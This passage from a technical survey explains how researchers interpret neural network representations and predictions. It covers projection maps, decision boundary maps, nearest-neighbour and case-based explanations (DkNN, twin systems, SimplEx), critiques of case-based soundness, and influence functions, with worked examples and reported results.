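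Jumps like this exaggerate the separation between clusters, because inputs that belong partly to both end up looking like typical members of one. Liu and colleagues also identify a local kind of jump, which breaks up continuous groups and creates small structures that are not in the data. They propose two scores for each dot:

- The perturbation score is the largest value of ‖f(x_i + λe) − y_i‖ over several directions e. It measures how far the dot moves when its input shifts by a set amount λ.
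- The singularity score is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of L at the dot. It is high when L is almost flat in some direction, because a tiny change in the input can then move the minimum a long way.

The singularity score is suited to detecting local breaks, but it can miss a jump between clusters. In the example above, the second derivative at −4.9 is about 0.96, so the objective is far from flat there, even though a slight change in p would move the dot to the other cluster. The perturbation score would detect this jump if λ were large enough.

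Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on representations from an image classifier, ResNet-18. They mapped photographs from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes the network was trained to recognise, together with photographs of textures that belonged to none of those classes. t-SNE placed many of the textures inside the class clusters, so an explanation based on position would treat them as ordinary members. The score separated textures from CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a random texture scored higher than a random CIFAR-10 image about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. The score is therefore useful for flagging suspicious dots, but a low score is weak evidence that a dot is reliable, and a stable dot can still have the wrong neighbours.

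### Putting the classifier's decision on the map

Even a well-placed dot doesn't show how the network turns the representation into class scores. Suppose the class depends only on the sign of the representation's third entry. Inputs represented as (10, 4, 0.5) and (10, 4, −0.5) get different classes, although their dots would probably be next to each other. An input represented as (40, −20, 0.5) gets the same class as the first, but its representation is far from both.

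Colouring the dots by predicted class shows what the network predicts for those inputs, but not what it would predict between them. *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision* (Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea, 2018) introduced decision boundary maps, which colour the background too. Once the data have been placed on the map, a second model learns to turn positions back into inputs. It generates an artificial input for every pixel, the classifier labels that input, and the pixel takes the colour of the label.

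The colours on a map can be wrong for most of its images. In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) measured how often an image's dot lay on the colour of the class the network predicted for it. With t-SNE on raw pixels, this happened for 96.8% of the handwritten digits in MNIST but only 25.3% of the house numbers in SVHN. The network classified 95.3% of the SVHN images correctly, so the fragmented map made an accurate classifier look inaccurate.

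Watkin and colleagues therefore arranged the images by their Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output when it is added to different sets of other pixels. Images that the network treats alike for similar reasons should have similar values, even if they differ in colour. Agreement rose to 85.4% on SVHN, although computing the values took about 21 hours. Agreement fell to 91.8% on MNIST and from 49.4% to 44.4% on four classes of CIFAR-10.

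Rauber and colleagues had seen every digit in SVHN split into light and dark groups, but in the new map Watkin and colleagues found separate zones only for the 3s and 7s, with light, grey and dark zones for the 3s. When they applied edge detection to those two classes alone, accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, twice the gain that Rauber and colleagues got for their convolutional network by applying it to all ten. But they had to know an image's class to decide whether to filter it, so the gain does not show that the network would do better on unlabelled images.

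DeepView takes the classifier into account when it measures distance. To compare two inputs, it takes evenly spaced points p_0, …, p_m along the straight line between them and adds up

(1 − λ) d_JS(f(p_(k−1)), f(p_k)) + λ ‖p_(k−1) − p_k‖

over all the steps. Here f gives the network's class probabilities, d_JS measures how much two sets of probabilities differ (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence), and λ was 0.65. Following the whole line matters because two images of ships may both get the label "ship" while the images between them get "car". Comparing only the ends would miss the boundaries in between. UMAP then draws the map from these distances, and the background shows the network's answer and its certainty at each position.

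Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 images. A vote among the five nearest dots matched the network's answer for 96.3% of them, compared with 18.3% on a UMAP map made from ordinary distances. This agreement is partly built in, because DeepView calculates its distances partly from the network's answers. Neat clusters on a DeepView map are therefore not evidence of neat clusters in the representation. The background colour was right for 99.5% of the images used to fit the mapping from positions back to images, but for only 83.3% of other images.

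DeepView can nevertheless show why a dot is worth checking. In one test, an image that the researchers had altered to fool the network appeared in a small area classified as "car", surrounded by an area classified as "ship". Artificial images from the small area still looked like ships to a person. In another test, the researchers trained a network on clothing images in which they had paired a small added pattern with a false label. The map showed some bags unexpectedly close to the trousers, and the artificial images for that area had the pattern in the top right corner. The pattern is a plausible reason for the wrong answers, but the reader has to spot it. Removing it from an image would test the explanation directly.

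A boundary on these maps can also mislead about a single input. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, found that the artificial inputs always lie on a two-dimensional surface within the much larger data space, so the map shows boundaries only where they cross this surface. A scan off this surface may be close to a boundary the map does not show, and moving its dot across the map does not correspond to the smallest change that would alter the diagnosis. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, partly address this by using brightness to show the distance to the nearest boundary in the data space.

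*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface instead. Its model uses 16 extra numbers to encode what the map lost about each input, and combines them with the input's position on the map to recreate the input. The user can change these numbers to pull part of the surface towards a chosen input. This lets the user see more of the space, but still only one surface at a time.

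### Describing the difference between two groups

*Interactive Explanations of Internal Representations of Neural Network Layers*, by Nauta, van Putten and colleagues, presents InterVENE, a tool meant to describe in words how two groups differ, which a coloured background does not do. The user draws a line around each group on a UMAP map of a layer. The tool then trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the original input features, to tell the groups apart. Nauta and colleagues tested it on data from 518 comatose patients.

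The network used 42 measurements of patients' brain activity to predict, with 79% accuracy, whether they would recover well after a cardiac arrest. A neurologist selected the groups with good and poor predictions, and the tree separated them with 91.3% accuracy. Its first split was based on bursts of activity, which the neurologist found plausible because bursts alternating with silence are typical of an inactive brain. Another tree separated two subgroups of patients with poor predictions with 91.2% accuracy, mainly by skewness, a statistical property. The neurologist could not check this by eye because skewness has to be calculated.

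A doctor could follow one patient's answers through the tree to see why the patient belongs to a group on the map, but this wouldn't necessarily explain the network's prediction. The network may have used other measurements that vary together with the ones in the tree. The groups also come from UMAP, which can create false clusters. Changing a patient's skewness and running the network again would test whether the prediction depends on skewness.

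The tool had most difficulty with the patients for whom an explanation mattered most. The network had confidently predicted a poor outcome for some people who went on to recover, an error that could lead doctors to stop treatment. InterVENE found no tree that separated these patients from those whose poor outcome the network had predicted correctly. Nauta and colleagues concluded that patients with similar measurements can have different outcomes, and suggested adding a class for cases where no safe prediction is possible. However, they limited the trees to three levels of questions and at least five patients in each final group, so the trees could also have missed a more complicated difference or one that affected only a few patients.

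## Explaining a prediction by its nearest training cases

A program can compare a patient's scan with the training cases in all the dimensions of the representation, without drawing a map, and show the closest ones. How much these cases explain depends on how the program measures similarity, which researchers have refined in several ways.

### The basic procedure

After training, the program runs every training input through the network and stores its activations at a chosen layer, together with its label. To explain a new prediction, it then:

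1. runs the new input, or query, through the network and records its activations at the same layer;
2. calculates the distance from the query's representation to each stored one;
3. sorts the training cases by distance;
4. shows the k nearest cases with their labels.

Showing the network's prediction for each of these cases also helps. If most of those predictions are wrong, its prediction for the query is suspect too.

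The number of cases shown, k, can change a viewer's impression. Suppose the five cases nearest to a scan are malignant, malignant, benign, benign and benign, at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. With k = 2, both cases shown are malignant. With k = 5, most are benign, and the benign cases are not much farther away than the malignant ones. Some systems search only among cases of the predicted class, so the cases shown always agree with the prediction and the viewer cannot see this kind of disagreement.

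The measure of distance matters too. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) tested several measures in three ways. The first test replaced the network's weights with random ones to check whether the retrieved cases depended on what the network had learned. The other two checked whether the retrieved cases came from the query's class or subclass. Some measures failed, and the cosine similarity of gradients did best. An example's gradient lists how the network's error on that example would change with each weight, so two examples have similar gradients if training on them would push the weights in similar directions. This measure does more than compare representations and comes close to estimating influence.

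### Which layer to search

In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) compared layers by how often the nearest training case's label matched the network's prediction. They used cosine distance and 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, agreement rose from 96.2% at the first layer to 99.8% at the last. On CIFAR-10, it was 32.8% after the first layer, 75.6% after the three main blocks, 87.7% after the final pooling step and 88.1% at the last layer. They concluded that the last layer was the best one to search.

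Much of this rise is expected, since training forces late layers to separate the classes, whatever features the network uses. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, a Wide-ResNet, outputs the class scores, so the nearest case there is the training image with the most similar scores. The pooling step before it did almost as well and retains more detail. Even at the last layer, the nearest case for about 12% of the CIFAR-10 images had a different label from the network's prediction, so a viewer might be shown a dog to explain a prediction of "cat".

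In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) examined the images that different layers of ResNet18, a network with 20 convolutional layers, retrieved for a photograph of a blue car on a white background. The first layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures, regardless of what they showed. Middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets, headlights and wheels. The deepest layers mostly retrieved vehicles, but some looked little like the query. An early layer may therefore provide cases that people find more convincing, even though they have less to do with the final decision.

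### Checking whether the layers agree

A search in one layer cannot reveal that an input had neighbours from another class earlier in the network. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search every layer and count the neighbours that disagree with each possible answer. If Ω_λ is the list of labels of the k nearest cases at layer λ, the nonconformity of input x with class j is

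α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of labels in Ω_λ that differ from j).

To judge whether a count is high, the method, DkNN for short, compares it with counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled inputs that the network did not train on. For each calibration input, it calculates the nonconformity with the true label. It then computes

p_j(x) = share of calibration inputs whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j).

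DkNN predicts the class with the largest p_j. That largest value is the prediction's credibility, and 1 minus the second-largest value is its confidence.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5. At successive layers, a query has 3, 4 and 5 neighbours labelled "cat", and the rest are labelled "dog". The nonconformity is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for "cat" and 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 for "dog". If ten calibration inputs have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 13, then p is 0.4 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". DkNN predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.9. An input can have high confidence but very low credibility, which means one class fits better than the others but still fits badly.

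Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. DkNN was about as accurate as the original networks, scoring 99.1% against their 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% against 90.6% on SVHN, and 93.6% against 93.4% on a set of traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel also tried inputs unlike anything in the training data and compared the average credibility with the average softmax probability.

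| Network trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax probability | DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | images of letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | house numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

The two columns are not on the same scale, since credibility is also low for some ordinary images that are hard to classify. But unlike a softmax threshold, a credibility threshold sets a known limit on false alarms if ordinary inputs resemble the calibration set. A warning for every credibility below 10% will then flag at most about a tenth of those inputs. When DkNN contradicted a test image's label with high credibility, the label was sometimes wrong, as with an MNIST 4 labelled as a 9.

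Comparing layers also offers some protection against images altered to fool a network. Under one standard attack on MNIST, the network classified 0.7% of the images correctly and DkNN classified 94.4% correctly. Under another attack, on the traffic signs, DkNN's accuracy was only 13.6%, compared with 6.5% for the network. Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on DkNN that made an image's first-layer representation resemble that of an image from another class. It succeeded for 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the SVHN images, although many of the altered images also looked ambiguous or wrong to people.

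In a well-known error, an image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Researchers presented this as a sign of racial bias. A later study examined the ten training cases in the "basketball" class that were nearest to the photograph at the last hidden layer. They showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air, and many had similar clothing and arm positions. The cases therefore suggested several possible reasons for the label but did not distinguish between them.

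Papernot and McDaniel then cropped the football out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket". The nearest cases were now white tennis players on green lawns, many of them in white clothes. The crop is better evidence than the nearest cases that the ball mattered, because it changed the input while the network stayed the same. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that the crop does not rule out that skin colour also mattered.

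### Weighting activations by their contribution

Distances between raw activations weight every activation equally, including those that hardly affect the predicted class. Twin systems are meant to correct this. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, define them as a network that makes predictions, paired with a separate case-based system that explains them using the same data and weights taken from the network. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, give the example of a farmer whose network predicts a grass yield of 23 tons for next week. The case-based twin might explain this prediction by citing a week two years earlier that had matching weather and fertiliser use and yielded 22.5 tons.

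In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) compare contributions instead of activations. If h_i is an activation in the last hidden layer and w_i is its weight for the predicted class, its contribution is

c_i = w_i h_i.

The contributions and the bias add up to the class score. Suppose the weights are (2, 0) and the query's activations are (1, 5). Two training cases of the same predicted class have activations of (1, 0) and (3, 5). By raw activations, (3, 5) is closer: its distance from the query is 2, while that of (1, 0) is 5. Multiplying the activations by the weights gives contributions of (2, 0) for the query, (2, 0) for the case at (1, 0) and (6, 0) for the case at (3, 5). By contributions, the case at (1, 0) matches the query exactly, because they differ only in the second activation, which has no effect on the class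 score.

Contributions also solve the rescaling problem, because multiplying an activation by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves w_i h_i unchanged.

If there are more layers between the activations and the class scores, a single multiplication is not enough, so Kenny and Keane use DeepLIFT. It works backwards through the network and divides the class score among the activations, relative to a reference input or activation. Calculating the contributions for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images took less than two hours on a laptop and needs to be done only once.

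On seven datasets of ordinary records, such as bank customers and patients, the class of the twin's nearest case matched the network's prediction 91.1% of the time on average with unweighted features and 99.0% with DeepLIFT contributions. Setting a feature to zero, the method from the Korean work of 1999 and 2000, reached 94.4%. The gain was larger for images.

| Image data and number of activations | Raw activations | Contributions |
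|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 128 | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 128 | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 128 | 81.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 78.3% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000, using a network pre-trained on other images | 70.5% | 98.4% |

However, this is a weak test of whether the twin finds the right case. Kenny and Keane removed the training cases that the network misclassified, so every remaining label matched the network's prediction. A system that picked a random case from the predicted class would have scored 100%. The contributions also carry information about the predicted class, because the program calculates them for whichever class the network chose. A stronger argument for contributions than the agreement figures is that their arithmetic ignores differences that could not have affected the score.

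The retrieved cases can make a strange error understandable. When a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0, the three nearest cases were all labelled 0 but looked like 6s. Keane and Kenny conclude that the network's answer was reasonable given its training examples. This is plausible, but only retraining the network without those examples would test whether they caused the error.

*NObSP* (2026) also retrieves cases by their contributions to the predicted class, but compares the contributions by cosine similarity, which does not account for how much they add to the class score in total.

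### Highlighting the parts that match

A viewer who sees two similar images side by side still has to guess which part of them mattered to the prediction. Kenny and Keane added heatmaps that mark the part of each image that produces the activation with the largest contribution. For a correctly classified 4, the maps marked the gap at the top, which distinguishes a 4 from a 9.

These heatmaps could not pick out several separate parts, and they worked only with certain network designs. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, proposed two alternatives. One uses the last convolutional layer, which produces a vector of activations for each position on a coarse grid over the image. The program:

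1. scores each position in the query by its importance for the predicted class, and selects the highest;
2. finds the query's 50 nearest training cases;
3. searches them for the position whose vector is closest to the selected one, skipping positions with less than a fifth of their own image's maximum importance;
4. draws a box around the matching part of each image.

The other alternative also works for networks without convolutional layers. It divides each image into about 30 patches of similar pixels. For each patch, it hides the rest of the image and runs the result through the network. This gives the patch an importance score and a representation, which the program uses to find a match.

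In one example, a network classified a zebra as a fence. The parts of the image that matched the nearest training photograph were blue background and grass, which suggested that the network had come to associate both with fences. The match shows that similar regions support the same class in both images, but not that the network learned the association from that photograph.

Kenny and colleagues tested the importance scores on 500 images from each of two datasets, one of birds and one of general photographs. They measured the predicted class's score after hiding the highlighted region or showing only that region. Class activation mapping, which weights each position's activations by their connections to the predicted class, did best overall. But on the general photographs, hiding one small region had little effect with any method, probably because the rest of the image contained enough evidence.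 A single box can therefore mark a real clue but leave out most of the reasons for the prediction. They also ran a large user study, which addressed the separate question of whether boxes help people.

### Rebuilding a representation from chosen examples

A list of nearest cases does not show how they combine to produce the network's output. SimplEx, which Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, finds a weighted mix of examples that approximates the query's representation. The examples come from a set that the user chooses, called the corpus. If h_c is the representation of corpus example c, SimplEx looks for weights w_c that minimise

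‖h − Σ_c w_c h_c‖,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the query's representation is (1, 1) and the corpus has examples at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 4). Matching the first entry requires 2w₂ = 1, so w₂ is 0.5. Matching the second requires 4w₃ = 1, so w₃ is 0.25, which leaves 0.25 for w₁. The examples at (0, 0) and (2, 0) are equally far from the query, but (2, 0) gets twice the weight. The weights therefore measure how much each example contributes to the mix, not how close it is to the query.

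Because the network's last step is linear, applying the same weights to the examples' class scores gives the query's class score. If a class score is the sum of the two entries, the examples score 0, 2 and 4, and the query scores 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. Mixing pixels or patient records would not work this way, because the earlier layers are not linear.

An exact match is possible only if the query lies in the region that the corpus encloses, here a triangle. For a query at (3, 3), the closest point in the triangle is (1, 2), an equal mix of (2, 0) and (0, 4). The distance between the query and its closest mix is the residual, which here is √5, or about 2.2. It limits how wrong the mixed scores can be:

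score error ≤ (the most that W can stretch a vector) × residual.

In the example, W can stretch a vector by at most √2, so the error can be at most about 3.2. The actual error is 3, since the query scores 6 and the mix scores 3. Users can take a large residual as a warning that the corpus cannot account for the query.

SimplEx also estimates which input features made each corpus example relevant. It starts from a baseline x⁰, such as a black image or an average patient, and moves in a straight line to the corpus example x^c. Along the way, it adds up how much each feature moves the representation. For feature i, the total is the integrated Jacobian

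j_i = (x_i^c − x_i⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂x_i dt,

where g is the part of the network that computes the representation, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the example. The result is a vector, so SimplEx reduces it to a number by measuring how far it points in the direction from the baseline's representation h⁰ to the query's:

p_i = (h − h⁰) · j_i / ‖h − h⁰‖².

Suppose the baseline's representation is (0, 0) and two features move it to the example at (0, 4), one by (0, 1) and the other by (0, 3). With the query at (1, 1), their values of p are 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the example's weight of 0.25 gives about 0.13 and 0.38. The features of the example at (2, 0) contribute the other 0.5, so the total is 1, as it always is when the mix is exact.

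Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer and on one that recognised MNIST digits. With corpora of 100 patients and 1,000 digits, about five examples were enough to reproduce the networks' representations and scores almost perfectly. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate and got worse with more neighbours, because irrelevant ones still had weight in the average. The comparison favours SimplEx because it chooses its weights to minimise the error that the test measures.

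More than one set of weights can be accurate. If example C lies halfway between examples A and B, then a mix of 75% A and 25% B equals an even mix of A and C, and a user could get either explanation. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no example's representation is a combination of the others' with weights that sum to one. This limits the corpus to one more example than the representation has entries. Both of their networks had representations with 50 entries, so corpora of 100 and 1,000 examples exceeded the limit.

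The choice of corpus can change the explanation even more. Crabbé and colleagues applied a risk model trained on American prostate cancer patients to British ones, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. With an American corpus, British patients tended to have larger residuals, which could warn a doctor that they differed from the patients the model was trained on. For one British patient whose outcome the model got wrong, the American corpus produced similar patients whom the model had classified correctly, while the most heavily weighted patient in a British corpus was one it had misclassified. Only the British corpus gave a reason to doubt the prediction, although the prediction and the patient's representation were the same with both.

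Kenny and colleagues object that SimplEx highlights features of the corpus examples but not of the query, and that it is computationally difficult to use on data more complex than MNIST. The corpus also doesn't have to come from the training set. A doctor can use familiar patients, but the network may not have been trained on them.

### Letting the neighbours make the prediction

SimplEx, twin systems and feature highlighting explain the network's prediction afterwards, without changing it. DkNN instead replaces the network's final step with a comparison of neighbours. EBE-DNN, the method of Dong and colleagues, does this more simply by using the representations from one layer to find the query's k nearest training cases and predicting their most common label.

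Each of the k nearest training cases has a weight of 1/k, and all others have a weight of zero. If seven of ten neighbours are cats and three are dogs, the weighted labels add up to 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so EBE-DNN predicts "cat". Only these ten cases affect the vote, so the explanation covers this last step completely.

Dong and colleagues compared EBE-DNN with the original ResNet18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. EBE-DNN matched or exceeded the network's accuracy with almost every layer on MNIST and with many layers on Fashion-MNIST. The middle layers did best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as the network with layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate with layer 15. The number of neighbours mattered far less than the layer, and Dong and colleagues consider ten a good compromise between accuracy and a short explanation. Choosing the best of 20 layers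 after seeing the results somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, unless the layer is chosen using separate images.

The success of middle layers is compatible with Yadav and Chaudhuri's preference for the last layer. Yadav and Chaudhuri measured agreement with the network's predictions, while Dong and colleagues measured agreement with the true labels. If neighbours in a middle layer correct some of the network's mistakes, they make a better classifier but cannot explain those mistakes.

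Two classifiers with similar accuracy can still disagree often. On the traffic signs, the original network was wrong for 6.6% of the images and DkNN for 6.4%. If none of these errors coincided, the two would have disagreed on 13% of the images. A hospital therefore cannot explain its existing network's diagnosis just by showing the neighbours behind a DkNN or EBE-DNN vote. It would have to adopt the vote as its classifier, or at least check that the vote and the network give the same answer for the patient. *Provenance Networks* (2025) trains a new kind of network to identify the training example that supports its prediction, so it does not explain an existing network either.

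Even when the neighbours decide the outcome, a viewer may not know what makes them similar. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that showing the neighbours can be impractical when each has hundreds or thousands of features. They instead look for the smallest change to the query that would alter the vote. In one example, changing 13 of an image's 784 pixels changed a single-nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction from 4 to 9. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) rewrites a nearest-neighbour classifier as a small neural network with the same decision boundary. Methods that trace a network's output to its input features can then explain the vote.

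EBE-DNN compares activations, whereas the classifier in the 4-and-9 example compared pixels, which people can see. The smallest change that alters EBE-DNN's vote would therefore be a list of changes to activations, which people cannot read. Explaining that change in terms of the image would require tracing it back through the original network's layers.

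## Whether the similar cases are the reason for the prediction

The nearest case may have nothing to do with the prediction it accompanies. Suppose a network's representation has two entries, its score is the first entry, and it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. It classifies a query at (0.1, 0) as positive. The nearest training case, at (−0.1, 0), is 0.2 away, but the network classifies it as negative. Another case, at (0.1, 3), is 3 away but has the same score as the query.

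Twin systems solve this problem by comparing contributions, because the second entry has a weight of zero. But a trained network no longer uses its training cases when it makes a prediction, so deleting the nearest case from the stored list changes the explanation and leaves the prediction the same. The case can be a cause of the prediction only if it helped to shape the weights during training, and the distance between representations does not measure that.

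### The argument that cases are unsound

An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the model. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that case-based explanation is sound only for models that decide by nearest neighbours or a similar method. EBE-DNN meets this condition, and so do some networks that compare inputs with learned prototypes. Dodge thinks that showing neighbours for any other model implies a decision method the model does not use. Dodge told an interviewer that "you are lying to people" in such cases.

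Dodge also objects that a list of neighbours leaves out the decision boundary. The same change to an input may reverse the prediction near the boundary but have no effect far from it. Dodge prefers explanations that refer to the boundary, such as telling a defendant that the model would have predicted reoffending if the defendant had had seven to ten prior offences. Distance is even less reliable when the data lack important features. For example, two drivers may look alike in an insurer's records because the records omit how much each driver drinks.

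A case-based explanation can also contradict the prediction it is meant to explain. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues generated explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One read: "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)". For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical individuals had the label that the model predicted.

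These contradictions are not necessarily errors by the model. For example, four of ten people with identical recorded features might have reoffended, while most people with slightly shorter or longer records did. A model that follows the overall trend would predict reoffending for all ten, and the ten cases would be poor evidence of its reasons. The study matched people on their recorded features, so the 16% figure does not apply to neighbours in a network's representation.

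A defender of nearest cases can reply that they are only a description. "The network represents this scan much like these five" can be true of any network, however it decides, and may be worth knowing. Dodge partly agrees, accepting that cases describe a decision and may add important context, but denies that they show how the model reached it or justify it. Dodge compares them to the bank robber Willie Sutton's supposed explanation for robbing banks, "That's where the money is", which is a fact about banks and leaves out Sutton's own motives. The defence works as long as nobody turns the description into "the network chose malignant because of these five scans". (Dodge also cites evidence that users dislike case-based explanations, but that is a separate question from whether the explanations are true.)

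### Testing the similarity measures

Similar cases should depend on the network even if they only describe it, so *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* compares the trained network with one that has random weights. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity passed this test when computed from the last hidden layer. They failed when computed from all hidden layers combined, because on some datasets the two networks ranked the training cases similarly, with a correlation above 0.7.

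For the subclass test, the researchers randomly merged the original classes into two, trained a network to tell only those two apart, and checked whether the most similar case came from the query's original class. The table gives average success rates on this test and the simpler class test across experiments with images, text and ordinary records. Influence functions, explained below, estimate the effect of removing a training case.

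| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | 62% | 64% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | 89% | 64% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | 58% | 28% |
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

Random choice among C equally common classes would succeed 1/C of the time, as *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) notes when applying the same tests. The last hidden layer was much better than the raw inputs at finding the right class, but no better at finding the right subclass. A nearest case from that layer may therefore have little in common with the query beyond its class.

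Dot products did badly because a long vector can have a large dot product with the query even when the two point in very different directions. If the query's vector has length 1, a training case of length 100 with a cosine of only 0.05 has a dot product of 5, while that of a case of length 1 cannot exceed 1. The researchers found that a few training images with extremely long vectors were retrieved for many different queries, whatever the query's class.

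The success of gradient cosine is partly built in. For a linear classifier, the researchers show that the measure splits into two factors. Applied to a network's last layer, ignoring the biases, their result is

cos(g, g′) = cos(r, r′) · cos(h, h′).

Here g is the gradient for an example, h is its representation, and r is its error vector, which is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the labelled class's probability. The second factor is ordinary similarity between representations, but the first depends on the labels. Suppose a two-class network gives a cat a 90% probability of being a cat and a dog a 90% probability of being a dog. Their error vectors are (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), which have a cosine of −1, while the error vectors of any two cats have a cosine of 1. If activations are never negative, this measure cannot rank a dog above a cat when the prediction is "cat".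 The 75% on the subclass test is better evidence, because the labels do not indicate the subclass.

The class and subclass tests were designed to assess plausibility. Few people would accept the explanation "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". But a measure could fail both tests and still correctly identify the training cases that affected the network most.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

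Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether the similar cases cause the prediction. They took 500 test images from each of their two datasets, removed each image's nearest training cases, and trained a new network from scratch. They compared the predicted class and the loss, a measure of error that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

On CIFAR-10, the prediction changed for 21.2% of the images when Yadav and Chaudhuri removed one neighbour and for 19.5% when they removed 20. On MNIST, it changed for at most 1%. The change in loss did not increase steadily with the number of removed neighbours either. They suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to make up for the removed ones.

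Retraining may account for most of these changes. Networks trained on the same data from different random starts often disagree about some images, and one image among 50,000 seems unlikely to determine a fifth of the predictions. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control run in which they retrained without removing any images. The average loss on CIFAR-10 fell after the removals, and the loss rose for only about 30% of the images. It should usually have risen if the neighbours had been supporting the predictions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the neighbours having a causal role.

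They also removed the images that influence functions ranked highest and got similar results on CIFAR-10, where predictions changed for 19% to 23% of 100 test images. However, this comparison is not very informative because, to save computation, they looked for influential images among only 1,000 training images and retrained only the last layer.

### Influence functions

Retraining a large network once for every training case is impractical. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the result without retraining by adapting a technique from statistics. Let L(z) be the loss on example z, and suppose the trained weights minimise R, the average loss over n training examples. If z gets a small extra weight ε, the new minimum is where

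∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0.

At the old minimum, ∇R is zero. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes ∇R by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The weights therefore move by

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive result means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z helped with this prediction, while a negative result means that z was harmful.

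The formula can be checked on a model that is a single number θ, with loss ½(θ − z)² and 100 training numbers that average 3. Training sets θ to 3, and H is 1. For a training number of 6 and a test number of 2, the gradients are −3 and 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 changes the test loss by −0.03. Recalculating the average without the 6 gives a change of −0.0298.

Influence differs from similarity in two ways. First, influence depends on how badly the model fits the training case. If the network gives one cat a 99% probability of being a cat and another 60%, the second has an error vector 40 times as long. A close match that the network classifies confidently can therefore have less influence than a more distant, ambiguous case. Second, H⁻¹ accounts for the other training cases. A case has less influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that would sharply increase the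 loss on many others.

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. The first relied on distances between pixels. When it classified a test photograph of a fish, nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly harmed the prediction. The second used the Inception v3 network with only its top layer retrained. Some of the training images that helped it most were dogs, although the network represented them very differently from the fish. These dogs may have helped set the boundary between the two classes, but an explanation by similar cases would never include them.

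The most influential training cases can also be similar to the case being predicted. Koh and Liang trained a linear model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They deliberately left only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The problem was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

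### Why the estimates can fail in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum. Deep networks have many minima, and people usually stop training before reaching one. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss for the 100 most influential training images, in a network with 2,616 weights.

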